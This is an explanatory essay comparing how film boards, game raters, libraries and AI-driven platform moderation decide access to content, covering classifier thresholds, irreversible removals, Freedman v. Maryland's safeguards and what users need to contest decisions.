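# Appeal and override mechanisms for AI systems that decide access to content: what film, game and library review can teach

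## How film boards, game raters, libraries and platforms decide what people may see

A content decision determines whether everyone, some people or no one may see a work, a post or an account. Film censors and librarians made such decisions long before computers existed, and game raters joined them in the 1990s. On social media, software now makes most moderation decisions, according to the Oversight Board's paper *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. The Board is an independent panel that reviews the decisions of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

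A person affected by a content decision can appeal it by asking the same body or another one to decide again. Someone with authority over the decision can also override it, meaning set it aside, whether or not anyone has appealed. What an appeal or override can achieve depends a good deal on who made the first decision, what they looked at, and whether the public had already seen the material.

### Film boards

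Film classification rests on law in some countries and on agreement within the trade in others. Australia's Classification Board works under a 1995 Act, and films, computer games and certain publications generally need a classification before anyone may legally distribute them, as the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement* explains. The Governor-General appoints the members. The states and territories regulate sale and exhibition under their own laws, with penalties that police can enforce, according to the annual reports of the Classification Board and Classification Review Board (2025).

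The American film rating system is voluntary. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the big studios, and the National Association of Theatre Owners set up the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA) to advise parents. Under the MPA's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), MPA members must submit every film they release in US cinemas. Anyone else may turn down a rating and release the film without one. However, most theatres prefer to show rated films, according to CARA's *Film Submissions for Ratings*.

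Britain classifies films through a mix of law and voluntary agreement. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), a non-profit body founded in 1912, classifies cinema films on behalf of the local authorities that license cinemas, and discs under the Video Recordings Act 1984. Its ratings for streaming services are voluntary, according to the BBFC's *What We Do*. A local authority can let a cinema show a film that has no BBFC rating, but the BBFC advises that Trading Standards officers can prosecute anyone who supplies an unrated disc that is not exempt.

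Whatever their legal footing, film boards rate films by having people watch the finished film and then discuss it. At the BBFC, a team of two watches each cinema film and writes a report with a synopsis, the difficult material and an argument for a particular rating. If the team is unsure, the film goes to a manager, then perhaps to a weekly staff meeting, and after that to senior management, as the BBFC's *How films get classified* describes. CARA's raters must be parents with no other tie to the entertainment industry. Each rater fills in a preliminary ballot, the group talks until it agrees on a rating, and each rater then completes a final ballot with reasons. They try to predict what most American parents would think, but they also follow some very specific rules. For example, one use of a harsher sexual swear word means at least a PG-13, and a second use means an R, unless two thirds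 of the raters vote that most parents would accept the lower rating.

The boards differ more in what they can do to a film. CARA can only attach one of five ratings, from G (all ages) to NC-17 (no one 17 or under), and a short description of the content that led to it. The BBFC can also offer a distributor a lower rating in exchange for cuts. Its *Cuts, Rejects and Appeals* gives the example of *Pineapple Express*, which got a 15 instead of an 18 after its distributor shortened a scene in which schoolboys buy drugs. If no age rating would deal with the problem, the BBFC can require cuts or, rarely, refuse to rate the film. Australia's board can also refuse classification.

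These reviews take time, and the volumes are small. CARA (2024) says it handles about 500 to 600 films a year. The BBFC (2026) reports 1,315 cinema features in 2025, the most in its history, and 4,373 submissions for disc. When HBO Max wanted its entire catalogue rated for a British launch, the BBFC estimated that the job would take its staff around 1,570 working days, so it built an AI tool to speed up the work. The tool flags violence, nudity, bad language and similar content for a person to review. BBFC staff still set every rating, and they finished in six months.

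Australia has gone further and lets software issue the decision itself. The Classification Board (2025) counted 405,659 classification decisions for 2024–25, of which its own members made 829. Nearly all the rest came from approved classification tools. These are questionnaires or programs whose results legally count as the Board's own decisions (Australian Classification, *Develop and use a classification tool*). Most of the tools' results concerned games.

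### Game raters

Boxed games are reviewed much like films. PEGI, the European rating body, has the publisher fill in a questionnaire about violence, sex, language and other content. Software turns the answers into a provisional rating. Human administrators then examine material from the game and confirm or change the rating before the publisher may print it on the packaging.

PEGI considers that method unworkable for online stores, where thousands of new games and apps appear every day. For those, rating authorities from Europe, North America, Brazil, Australia and South Korea formed the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC). Its questionnaire combines the criteria of all participating boards. A developer answers it once, while submitting a game to a store, and immediately receives a separate rating for each region. The same answers can produce different ratings. For example, a game declared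 to contain casino-style simulated gambling automatically gets an R 18+ in Australia under a September 2024 rule, while other regions rate it by their own criteria. According to IARC, the developer also receives a certificate number for transferring the ratings to other participating stores.

Nobody at a rating board has looked at the game by this point. The software has rated the developer's description of it, so an honest mistake or a convenient omission can carry over into the rating on the store page. The boards rely on checks after release. They search for keywords, examine the most downloaded titles and respond to requests from publishers and consumers. If they find an error, they can quickly correct the rating in the stores. By IARC's count, more than 19 million games and apps have been published with its ratings, far more than a panel could view. The BBFC, a film board, also rates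 from a description for cinema showings of plays or concerts that took place within the past week, because there is no footage to submit.

### Libraries

Librarians first choose what to buy, usually under a written collection policy and with the help of published reviews. People can still lawfully buy or read a rejected book elsewhere, so the decision restricts access less than a film board's refusal does.

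Library disputes mostly concern books already on the shelf. In the usual American procedure, a reader or parent who objects to a book submits a written request for reconsideration. A review committee reads the book and recommends that the library keep it, move it to another section, restrict it or withdraw it. The library trustees or school board then make the final decision. The procedure is slow and meant for small numbers of requests. A large library may add thousands of titles in a year and receive a few formal requests, or none.

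### Automated moderation, step by step

Platforms generally publish first and check afterwards, though some checks run while the user is still writing. The steps below simplify a pipeline that differs from company to company.

Software first compares a digital fingerprint of an image or video with a bank of items on which the company has already ruled. Meta calls its version Media Matching Service banks. Human reviewers make the original rulings, and the software applies them to every later copy. This is fast and consistent, but it also repeats reviewers' mistakes. After a Meta reviewer mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank, the system removed the picture on a mass scale. A company can also fail to bank an image that it should. Meta banked a sexualised AI-generated image resembling an American public figure after seeing press coverage, but it did not bank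 a similar image resembling an Indian public figure until the Oversight Board asked about it.

Material that matches nothing goes to a classifier, a program trained on many examples labelled as breaking a rule or not. It gives each new post a score that roughly estimates how likely the post is to break the rule. The company sets a threshold, and the software removes any post that scores above it. Meta's systems also factor in how severe the violation would be and how fast the post is spreading.

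Some systems can then give the post and the policy text to a large language model and ask for a ruling and a reason. A classifier learns the rule only from past examples, so changing the rule usually requires new examples and more training. With a language model, the company can edit the policy text. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, note growing interest in this use among researchers and platforms. The Oversight Board thinks such models may understand context better and explain decisions to users, but it doubts that a model trained mainly on machine-translated English will catch humour or cultural nuance in a language such as Amharic. The explanations should also be treated with some caution, since the reason a model gives need not be what produced its ruling.

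Posts that remain doubtful go to a human reviewer. The reviewer's decision may then enter a bank or become a training example, so one person's judgement can affect many other posts. But a case can also be decided, including on appeal, with no person involved. Meta's software removed a video of a strike during Israeli operations in Gaza, and then rejected the user's appeal, based only on a classifier score.

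### What moving the threshold does

A classifier can make two kinds of error. A *wrongful removal* is a restriction that the rules, correctly applied, did not call for. A *missed violation* is content that stays available although the rules, correctly applied, called for a restriction. Moving the classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

Suppose that 1,000 posts come in, and that 100 of them really break the rule. The classifier scores each post between 0 and 1. With invented but not unreasonable numbers, three possible thresholds give these results:

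| Remove posts scoring at least | Posts removed | Wrongful removals | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 135 | 50 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 295 | 200 | 5 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 25 more violations but wrongly removes 40 more harmless posts, or 1.6 for each extra violation caught. Lowering it again to 0.5 catches only 10 more violations and wrongly removes another 150 posts, or 15 for each. The ratio rises because harmless posts far outnumber violations and make up most of the posts with lower scores.

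The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If one missed violation does as much harm as five wrongful removals, the total harm at 0.7 is 50 + (5 × 15) = 125, against 210 at 0.9 and 225 at 0.5, so 0.7 is the best of these settings. If the ratio is twenty to one, 0.5 is the best. The classifier cannot supply that ratio, so somebody at the company has to choose it, openly or by default. Users normally see neither the ratio nor the threshold.

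Meta did this after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. It temporarily lowered the thresholds for posts from Israel and Gaza under its rules on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. The Oversight Board concluded that the change made Meta less likely to miss violations but also led to drastic removal of non-violating posts about the conflict.

A company can reduce both errors at once, but this takes more work than changing the threshold. In the invented example, it could remove posts automatically at 0.9 and send everything between 0.5 and 0.9 to human reviewers. If the reviewers made no mistakes, 10 wrongful removals and 5 missed violations would remain, but they would have to review 225 of every thousand posts. A large platform could not review that many, so this approach could work there only if the range sent to reviewers were much narrower.

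The company can also improve the classifier. Meta's nudity classifier removed a Brazilian Instagram post that showed symptoms of breast cancer, although the rules allowed such images and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese. Meta then improved its detection of signs that a post is about breast cancer, including text in the image. Over 30 days in early 2023, the improvements helped send to human review 2,500 pieces of content that the earlier system would have removed.

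### Before and after publication

Review before publication makes the creator wait, but it lets the board correct a mistake before any audience has seen the work. Review after publication does not delay the creator, but a missed violation reaches people until someone notices it, and a wrongful removal interrupts something already in circulation. PEGI's two procedures suggest that volume strongly influences which arrangement an institution adopts. PEGI checks boxed games in advance but stopped doing so for online stores because there were too many games.

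The distinction is not absolute, because Meta now warns some users before they publish a post that it may break a rule, which leaves them free to edit it. More than 100 million pieces of content triggered these warnings in 12 weeks of 2023. At that rate, Meta's software would make over 400 million such judgements a year, so the platform figure in the table below is a minimum.

The amount of context a reviewer sees matters as much as the timing of the review. CARA's raters judge a violent scene within the whole film, while a moderation system may have only one picture and a caption. In a Polish case that Meta's systems missed, a post showed a striped curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about curtains that hang themselves. A reader had to connect the colours with the wording to recognise the post as a call for suicide. The user's profile, which contained an admission of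 transphobia, removed most of the remaining doubt.

| | Film boards | Online games through IARC | Libraries | Large platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before or after publication** | Normally before release | Rating at release, checks afterwards | Selection before shelving, reconsideration afterwards | Mostly after posting |
| **Who decides** | Professional examiners, parent raters or appointed members | Software, from the developer's answers; rating boards check some results | Librarians; for challenges, a committee and a governing board | Software, with human reviewers for some cases |
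| **What they judge** | The whole film | A description of the game | The whole book | Usually one post, often with little context |
| **Possible outcomes** | Age rating; cuts in Britain; refusal in Britain and Australia | Age rating and content notices for each region | Buy or pass over; keep, move, restrict or withdraw | Leave up, label, add a warning, limit by age, stop recommending, remove; penalise the account |
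| **Decisions a year** | Hundreds to a few thousand per board | Hundreds of thousands | Up to thousands of selections per library; few formal challenges | Hundreds of millions at least |

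## When a content decision cannot be undone

An appeal can change a decision without undoing its effects. If a board clears a film a week after a festival, the film has still missed the festival. An *irreversible decision* is a content decision whose main effects remain even if someone later reverses it on paper. The definition covers only main effects because nearly every decision leaves some trace. If a platform hides a holiday photo for an hour and then restores it with all its comments, a few people may have missed it, but the decision was still reversible.

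Irreversibility is different from severity, which is how much harm a decision does. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that Duncan Edmonstone, a British man with stage four lung cancer, lost his Facebook account for 12 days in 2025, and with it access to the private patient groups he called his lifeline. The loss was severe, but the groups were still there when Meta let him back in. A band that loses its only announcement of tonight's concert suffers far less, but restoring the post tomorrow can't undo the harm.

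Irreversibility is also different from finality, which means that no further appeal is available. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with her husband on Facebook and Instagram, where they had nearly a million followers. Meta flagged the accounts for deletion in March 2026. A week after she appealed, it told her that all her information would be "permanently deleted" and that she could not request another review. The ban on further review made the decision final, but the decision would become irreversible only once Meta had erased the data, because until then its staff could still restore the accounts.

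### How a reversal comes too late

A decision is most clearly irreversible when it destroys the material itself. TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman’s ‘digital memories’* describes a user who lost two decades of memories and whose case Meta's AI then closed. If a company erases the only copy of someone's photographs, a successful appeal can restore the account but not the photographs.

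Sometimes the material survives, but access to it comes too late to be useful. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that in October 2026, about two weeks before the US midterm elections, Meta blocked the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump. Meta apologised, but that could not give the movement back the days it had lost before the election.

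Income and contacts can also disappear while everything on the page stays intact. Joe Thomas, who sells epoxy countertops in South Carolina, let Meta's own AI agent post to his business pages. Meta's moderation then disabled the pages on suspicion that the agent was a hacker, according to Bot Mutiny's *Man Sues Meta After Muse AI Agent Linked Pages Disabled* (2026). Thomas found his customers through Facebook advertising, and he claims in his lawsuit that he lost at least $25,000 of work while his page was down. A court could award him damages, but restoring the page would not bring back customers who had hired somebody else.

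A company cannot fully undo a report to the police. It can restore the account and withdraw the accusation, but officers will already have read the report, and the suspect may have spent months under investigation.

Leaving something up can be just as irreversible as taking it down. In the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed the posts only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. It then removed them and closed the account, but by then she had received a barrage of threats and had restricted her personal and professional life for her own safety. The Oversight Board's paper on automation mentions a worse case in Pakistan, where an 18-year-old woman's father and uncle reportedly shot her dead after an altered photograph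 of her with a man went viral.

A moderator cannot avoid irreversible mistakes by always removing doubtful content or always leaving it up. Removal will sometimes destroy something irreplaceable, and leaving content up will sometimes expose a person to harm that taking it down later cannot repair.

### Films that miss their opening and books that leave the shelf

A decision to refuse a film can be reversible for one person and irreversible for another, so it is necessary to ask whose loss is at stake. In the 1950s, United Artists waited four months for a first court ruling against Maryland's film censors and six months for final victory. The U.S. Supreme Court cited this delay in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) and observed that an exhibitor who wins may find that the best opportunity to show the film has gone. The refusal has no lasting effect on someone who watches the film years later, but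 it may be irreversible for the distributor, whose advertising and bookings were tied to a date.

Withdrawing a library book can usually be reversed. The library can put the copy back or buy another, and in the meantime many readers can find the book elsewhere. Libraries usually leave a challenged book on the shelf during review, so readers don't lose access even temporarily. But a library that pulps its only copy of an out-of-print local history may be unable to replace it, and a school that returns a novel to the shelf after two years is too late for the pupils who left in between.

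### Deleted evidence of war crimes

Videos posted by soldiers, victims and witnesses have helped prosecutors convict people of war crimes. Much of this footage is violent, and some comes from armed groups, so it resembles the material platforms train their software to remove.

In 2020 Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 posts and videos it had cited in its reports since 2007 and found that 619 of them, or 11%, were gone. Its report *Video Unavailable* describes the consequences for investigators. The Syrian Archive, a group that catalogues evidence of atrocities in Syria, estimated that 21% of the nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos it had logged were no longer available (The Economist, 2020). That figure may include videos that uploaders removed themselves.

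Footage removed from view may still exist. YouTube restored at least one item two years after taking it down, and Facebook sometimes kept removed content for much longer than the 90 days it promised on a valid request. But Human Rights Watch could not establish how long the companies generally kept such material, or whether they ever deleted it. An investigator who starts work years after a massacre can use a company's copy only if it still exists and there is a legal way to obtain it. International investigators generally cannot use warrants, as national police can.

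Anyone asking for a removed video also has to know that it existed. YouTube removed about 6.1 million videos in the first three months of 2020. Its software flagged 93.4% of them, and about half of those came down before any user had seen them. Outside the company, only the uploader knows about these unseen videos, so only the uploader can ask for them. If the uploader has died or lost the phone, a wrongful removal may never be appealed.

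Closing an account makes the problem worse because it removes every video at once. In October 2025, YouTube deleted the accounts of three Palestinian human rights groups, which held more than 700 videos (Mazurov and Valdez, *YouTube Quietly Erased More Than 700 Videos Documenting Israeli Human Rights Violations*, 2025). The cause was US sanctions against the groups, not a classifier error, but the loss to the public record is the same. If the groups kept copies, they can limit that loss by publishing them elsewhere.

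### False child-abuse matches

In February 2021, Google's software flagged photographs that two fathers, one in San Francisco and one in Houston, had taken of their small children's infected genitals at the request of medical professionals. According to the digital rights group EFF, Google reported both men to the authorities without telling them, and local police investigated. Google employees also looked through all of the San Francisco father's family photos. The flagged pictures were new and could not have matched a fingerprint of known abuse images, so a classifier must have picked them out.

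The San Francisco case became public in 2022. The police investigated the father, identified only as Mark, for nearly ten months, according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*. Officers issued search warrants for everything in his Google account, including his messages, internet searches and location data, and concluded that no crime had occurred. Gizmodo reports that Mark appealed again with the police report, and that Google refused again. He lost his emails, contacts and pictures of his son's first years. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his phone company.

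The investigation was irreversible from the day the police opened his account. The loss of his data was at first final only because Google chose not to restore what it still held. An institution can fix the data loss by changing its appeal rules, but it can prevent the investigation only by checking more carefully before it sends the report.

Google filed more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material in 2021 and disabled more than 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). The totals do not separate out mistakes. Google now says that a person reviews all newly identified material before the company acts on it, and that its response can range from a warning to closing the account. Users get at most two appeals. These measures should help, but human reviewers can also be wrong. According to EFF, Google employees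 overseeing the software in 2021 also mistook the fathers' medical photos for abuse.

Meta's users described similar accusations in 2025, when more than 500 people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them, often under its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta banned one former teacher from London in May, and the BBC understood that a human moderator confirmed the ban in June. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and apologised. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, the company banned him again, this time from Facebook as well. He said he was afraid that the police would knock on his door. These events don't establish that Meta reported him, but the apology did not remove his fear.

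Appeals could be very fast or very slow. A woman in the San Francisco Bay Area had her appeal refused in less than a minute, according to ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*, and Meta restored her account only after a reporter intervened. A Calgary DJ told CTV News that he had waited about 130 days for any answer while his business suffered. In July 2025 Meta also widened its rule so that it could disable an account entirely for liking or saving infringing content, according to Schneider's *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* (2025). A person can like a post by accident, so this kind of evidence needs more careful review before a permanent ban.

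The complaints continued in 2026. The Oversight Board received more than 750 valid comments on its first account-ban case, many from people who said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child abuse material. Some could not download their own content after the ban. Meta says its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools had banned the five accounts the New York Times asked about. Even if the new tools are better, users cannot tell from a lower error rate whether Meta can repair the errors that remain.

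### The safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*

American courts faced a version of this problem when states still censored films. Maryland required exhibitors to submit every film except newsreels to a state board before showing it. In 1962 Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore theatre owner, showed a film without a licence to test the law. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*, he used *Revenge at Daybreak*, a French film about the Irish revolution, and nobody was likely to object to it. The state admitted that it would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway.

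The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It accepted that a state could require advance submission, but only with three safeguards.

1. **The censor bears the burden of proof.** Maryland made the exhibitor go to court and persuade the judges that the law protected the film. The Supreme Court placed that burden on the state, because the state should have to justify a restriction on speech. A censor's business is to censor, the justices reasoned, so he may care less about free expression than an independent court does. An exhibitor may also have too little at stake in one film to pay for a long case.
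2. **Any restraint before a court ruling must be brief.** The censor must either license the film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and until the court rules may do no more than preserve the status quo. The justices trusted only a court that had heard both sides to impose a final ban. If the censor could block a film for as long as the case lasted, his opinion would in practice be final.
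3. **The court must decide promptly.** An official refusal can frighten exhibitors even after a temporary ban has expired, and a film can lose its best release date. The Court pointed to New York's procedure for obscene books, under which a judge held a hearing one day after the two sides had set out their dispute and ruled within two days of its end. It also suggested letting distributors submit films early enough to settle any dispute before the opening.

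The justices noted that Maryland's highest court had overturned the censors in every reported case. They listed only three cases, all of which someone had chosen to appeal, so the record does not show how often the censors were wrong overall. Justices Douglas and Black agreed with the result but thought no film censorship was permissible, however quick.

Three years later the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same test in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack*. A Chicago ordinance allowed 50 to 57 days for the administrative process before a court case began, and the Court held that this was too long. The average dispute at Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions under EU law, takes 65 days, according to its *Transparency Report*. The two periods are not equivalent, because the European one runs to the end of the review, but both are long for a person waiting to publish.

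*Freedman* does not bind Meta or YouTube, because the First and Fourteenth Amendments restrict the government, and a private company that removes a post under its own rules is generally not acting for the state. For the same reason, CARA, the film industry's own rating body, does not need to go to court before it rates a film NC-17. A law requiring users to submit posts to an official before publication would raise the constitutional question again.

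A platform could still adopt the safeguards voluntarily, but it would have to decide what "status quo" means. Preserving the status quo keeps an unreleased film unreleased during review, but it would leave up a post that has been online for a month. Leaving a post up is a reasonable starting point for a disputed joke but a terrible one for a picture of a bullseye over somebody's face. The choice has to depend on how much harm each possible mistake would cause.

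### Comparing the permanent losses

A small model makes the comparison clearer. It considers one post that may or may not break a rule, and asks what the platform should do with it until a reviewer decides. The quantities are:

- *p*, the probability that the post breaks the rule;
- *h*, the harm it does each day if it breaks the rule and stays up;
- *w*, the loss each day if it does not break the rule and the platform withholds it;
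- *a* and *b*, the parts of *h* and *w* respectively that no later reversal restores;
- *T*, the number of days until the review ends.

For simplicity, the reviewer always gets the right answer, and the model counts only losses that remain afterwards. The expected permanent loss is then:

- if the post stays up: *p* × *h* × *a* × *T*;
- if the platform withholds it: (1 − *p*) × *w* × *b* × *T*.

Suppose that *p* is 0.4, *h* is 10 and half of that harm is permanent. Leaving the post up causes an expected 0.4 × 10 × 0.5 = 2 units of permanent harm a day. Suppose also that *w* is 5 and 60% of that loss is permanent. Withholding the post causes an expected 0.6 × 5 × 0.6 = 1.8 units of permanent loss a day, so the choice is close.

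Deletion adds a further loss if the post is harmless and the platform destroys the only copy. Suppose that loss is 50 units. The post has a 60% chance of being harmless, so deletion adds 30 units to the expected loss, however short the review is. Now suppose an age gate or reduced reach would prevent 80% of the harm from a bad post, and would do a harmless post 30% of the harm that withholding it would. The expected loss is then (0.2 × 2) + (0.3 × 1.8) = 0.94 units a day.

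| What the platform does during review | Expected permanent loss, one-day review | Expected permanent loss, 65-day review |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the post up | 2.0 | 130 |
| Withholds it and keeps the data | 1.8 | 117 |
| Uses an age gate or reduces its reach | 0.94 | 61.1 |
| Deletes it | 31.8 | 147 |

With these numbers, speed matters more than the choice of a temporary measure. Leaving the post up for one day results in a loss of 2 units, while the best option over 65 days results in a loss of 61.1. Deletion is the worst choice in both columns, and the table understates the loss from it, because a reviewer cannot properly check a post that no longer exists. Platforms often fail to supply the content of suspended accounts to Appeals Centre Europe, which shows that this difficulty arises in practice, whatever the reason the material is missing.

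As long as the daily losses stay constant, a longer review does not change whether it is better to leave the post up or withhold it, because *T* multiplies both losses. But suppose that wrongly withholding a harmless campaign post causes a permanent loss of 3 units a day until an election three days away, and no loss afterwards. A one-day review loses 3 units. By day 3 all 9 are lost, and a review that ends then or on day 65 recovers none of them. For such posts, the average review time is a poor guide, and the review needs a deadline tied to the event.

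### When a temporary measure is better than deletion

In this example, the age gate is the best choice when the probability of a violation is between about 18% and 68%. Below that range, the platform should leave the post alone, because the restriction would mostly burden harmless material. Above it, withholding the post is better, because the harm that gets past the gate outweighs the benefit of keeping the post available. The exact limits depend on the invented numbers, but a partial restriction is most useful when the platform is unsure whether the post is a violation.

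A measure used instead of removal, such as an age gate or a label, has to reduce the particular harm the content may cause. In December 2025 a Czech photographer complained to Appeals Centre Europe that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules required. The centre recommended restoring the image with access limited to adults, and Meta did so in March 2026. An age gate at the start would have dealt with the concern about children and spared adults a wait of roughly three months. A label on a sexual deepfake would do much less. The Oversight Board points out that the harm comes from people sharing and seeing the image, and viewers can still do both when they know it is fake. Leaving a credible threat of violence visible while waiting for a decision would be reckless even if the probability of violence were fairly low.

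Accounts need their own temporary measures. Meta does not suspend Instagram accounts for a fixed period. Short of a permanent ban, it only blocks them from broadcasting live. It had done this ten times to the user who threatened the journalist, but he could still publish pictures. The Oversight Board suggested a read-only mode, in which a user keeps the account but cannot post for a set time. It accepted the permanent ban in this case, but thought a long, time-limited suspension might be fairer where there were mitigating circumstances. Read-only access would also let someone banned by mistake keep their contacts and photographs during an appeal. If Meta suspected that a hacker controlled the account, it would first need to verify the owner.

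When the platform must take material out of view, it can still keep a copy. If the post in the model has a 95% chance of breaking the rule, withholding it is clearly better than an age gate, but deleting it adds an expected loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units without further reducing the harm to the public. However, a stored intimate image can leak, and the person in it may reasonably want every copy gone. The platform should therefore restrict access to the stored copy and set a deletion date after the last possible appeal, with a longer period for probable evidence of serious crimes.

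In 2020, Human Rights Watch proposed that an independent organisation preserve war-crimes footage removed by platforms, much as one already did for child sexual abuse material. US platforms that found child sexual abuse material had to remove it from view, preserve it for 90 days and send a copy with its metadata to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit organisation that may legally keep it indefinitely and alerts the police. With a similar system for war-crimes footage, companies could remove a violent video quickly, and a prosecutor who began an investigation years later could still request it.

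## What a person needs in order to contest a decision

A platform that keeps a copy of a removed video can restore it, but someone must first persuade the platform that the removal was wrong. *Contestability* means that people affected by a system's decision can learn of it, understand it well enough to dispute it, and get it reconsidered. An appeal button alone is not enough, because a user who doesn't know which rule they supposedly broke can do little more than ask the platform to look again.

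### Three definitions of contestability

Scholars disagree about how much "contestability" should cover. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) cite a very broad definition by Alfrink and colleagues, who expect contestability to protect people from mistaken, unaccountable and unjust decisions by guaranteeing that a human can step in. Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui report in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* that Alfrink's group applies the idea to every stage of a system's life, from the business case to monitoring after launch. On this view, users could dispute a platform's choice to use a nudity classifier at all, as well as how it classified a particular photo.

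Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contestability For Content Moderation*, want users to be able to shape how the system decides. They call contestability "in band", meaning that the company builds it into the system, whereas an appeal may run separately. They give the example of Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended under its real-name policy. Facebook's software systematically suspended Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill. Many appealed, and Facebook let Brown Eyes use his name again, but the appeals did not change the software. Facebook changed its process only after the community went to the press.

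Huang and Grote define contestability narrowly, as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that the decision-maker revoke a decision. "Revoke" here also covers reviewing the decision, correcting it or running the procedure again. They keep the definition narrow because a person disputing one decision needs different information from a public deciding whether to accept the whole system. For example, a classifier's overall accuracy may help to justify using it, but doesn't show whether it was right about a particular user's post.

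The narrow definition is easier to test, since an auditor can check what information each user received. But Vaccaro and colleagues' definition is better for errors that repeat. Under the narrow definition, Facebook's real-name system would count as contestable if every suspended user got enough information to win their account back, even if the software kept suspending people with similar names.

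### Explanation, recourse and appeal

People often use "contestability" to mean several other things a platform might offer. The table separates these using a breast-cancer post from Brazil that Meta's nudity classifier removed even though the rules allowed it. The messages in the table are invented.

| | What it gives the user | A message about the removed post |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation** | An account of how the decision came about | "Our software detected a bare nipple." |
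| **Recourse** | Advice on getting a better decision next time | "Crop the photo and post it again." |
| **Appeal** | A new decision on request | "Press here if you want us to check again." |
| **Contestability** | The means to show that the decision was wrong | "We removed this under our nudity rule, which has an exception for breast-cancer awareness. Tell our reviewer if it applies." |

The recourse message is the most misleading, because it asks the user to change a post that broke no rule, as if the removal were correct. Huang and Grote describe recourse as cooperative and contestation as adversarial. Someone seeking recourse accepts the decision and wants to do better, while someone contesting it suspects an error that the company may prefer to hide.

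The same kind of explanation can help a person seek recourse or contest a decision. A *counterfactual explanation* describes how the result would have changed if some fact had been different, such as "we would have approved the loan if you earned $5,000 more". The useful facts for recourse are ones the person can change, while those for contesting a decision are usually ones that should never have counted. For example, suppose Facebook had told Brown Eyes that it would have left his account alone if his surname were Brown. That explanation would have given him excellent grounds for a complaint, although changing his surname would not have been a reasonable solution.

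Finding such grounds can require many tests. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected job applicant who would still have been rejected as a white woman or as a man of her own race, but would have got an interview as a white man. To rule out discrimination on two characteristics, someone must therefore test changing each one alone and both together. With *n* characteristics there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, or 1,023 for ten. A company that chooses which results to disclose can leave out the embarrassing ones.

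Huang and Grote propose letting people choose a limited number of changes and test whether each would alter the decision. On a platform, a user could check whether a post would stay up without a particular word. Spammers could use the same tool to find wording that gets past the classifier, so the platform would have to keep the number of tests small. Such tests are also a poor way to find errors in the underlying data. In the case of the Colombian cartoon, a test might have shown that an altered picture would stay up, but not that a reviewer had mistakenly added the original to the bank of images to be removed.

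### Notice

Lyons and colleagues, whose model Hirsbrunner and colleagues summarise, describe contestation as a sequence. The system makes a decision, the person learns of it and that they can contest it, they receive an explanation, and then they have some way to start a review. If an early step is missing, the later ones are of little use.

The two fathers whom Google reported over medical photographs could appeal the loss of their accounts, but they did not know about the report and so could not challenge it before the police acted.

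Users can also miss less drastic decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues cite evidence that platforms restricted the visibility of disabled and LGBTQ+ users. If a platform does this without telling the user, their post still looks normal to them, and they may conclude that nobody found it interesting.

Film distributors usually know that a decision has been made, because they ask for it and the board sends it to them. The BBFC's *Terms and conditions* give the distributor of a video work 42 days to appeal from the day it receives the offer of a rating.

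### The rule and the evidence

Vaccaro and colleagues used Francie Latour's experience as a case study. After a man directed a racist slur at her two young sons while she was grocery shopping, Latour described the incident on Facebook and quoted his words. Facebook deleted the post within 20 minutes, with a brief message that it violated the company's standards. Facebook didn't name the rule or the offending words, so she had to guess what to disprove. With that information, she could have answered that she was quoting an attacker.

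When the BBFC refuses to rate a work, it sends the company a letter with detailed reasons. It also publishes details of its interventions. Any distributor dissatisfied with a rating can ask for a free reconsideration, which normally takes less than ten working days. The distributor can also appeal to an outside body, either afterwards or instead.

British Columbia requires more from an appellant at the start. According to Consumer Protection BC's *Reconsiderations for rating decisions*, a licensed distributor requesting reconsideration must use specific examples to explain what the regulator did wrong, such as misapplying the law or relying on irrelevant information. The distributor must also check what fees apply. A distributor would struggle to write such a request without knowing the reasons for the rating, so an institution that demands more from appellants needs to disclose more to them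 first.

Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. They think a serious possibility of error should be enough to start a review. The BBFC requires only that the distributor be dissatisfied, which is workable with a few thousand submissions a year. Requiring proof of error before a review makes the review almost pointless, since its purpose is to find out whether there was an error.

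A user also needs to know what evidence the decision-maker relied on. The user who posted the Gaza strike video could not rebut a classifier score. A timestamp and a description of the image that supposedly broke the rule would have given them something to dispute.

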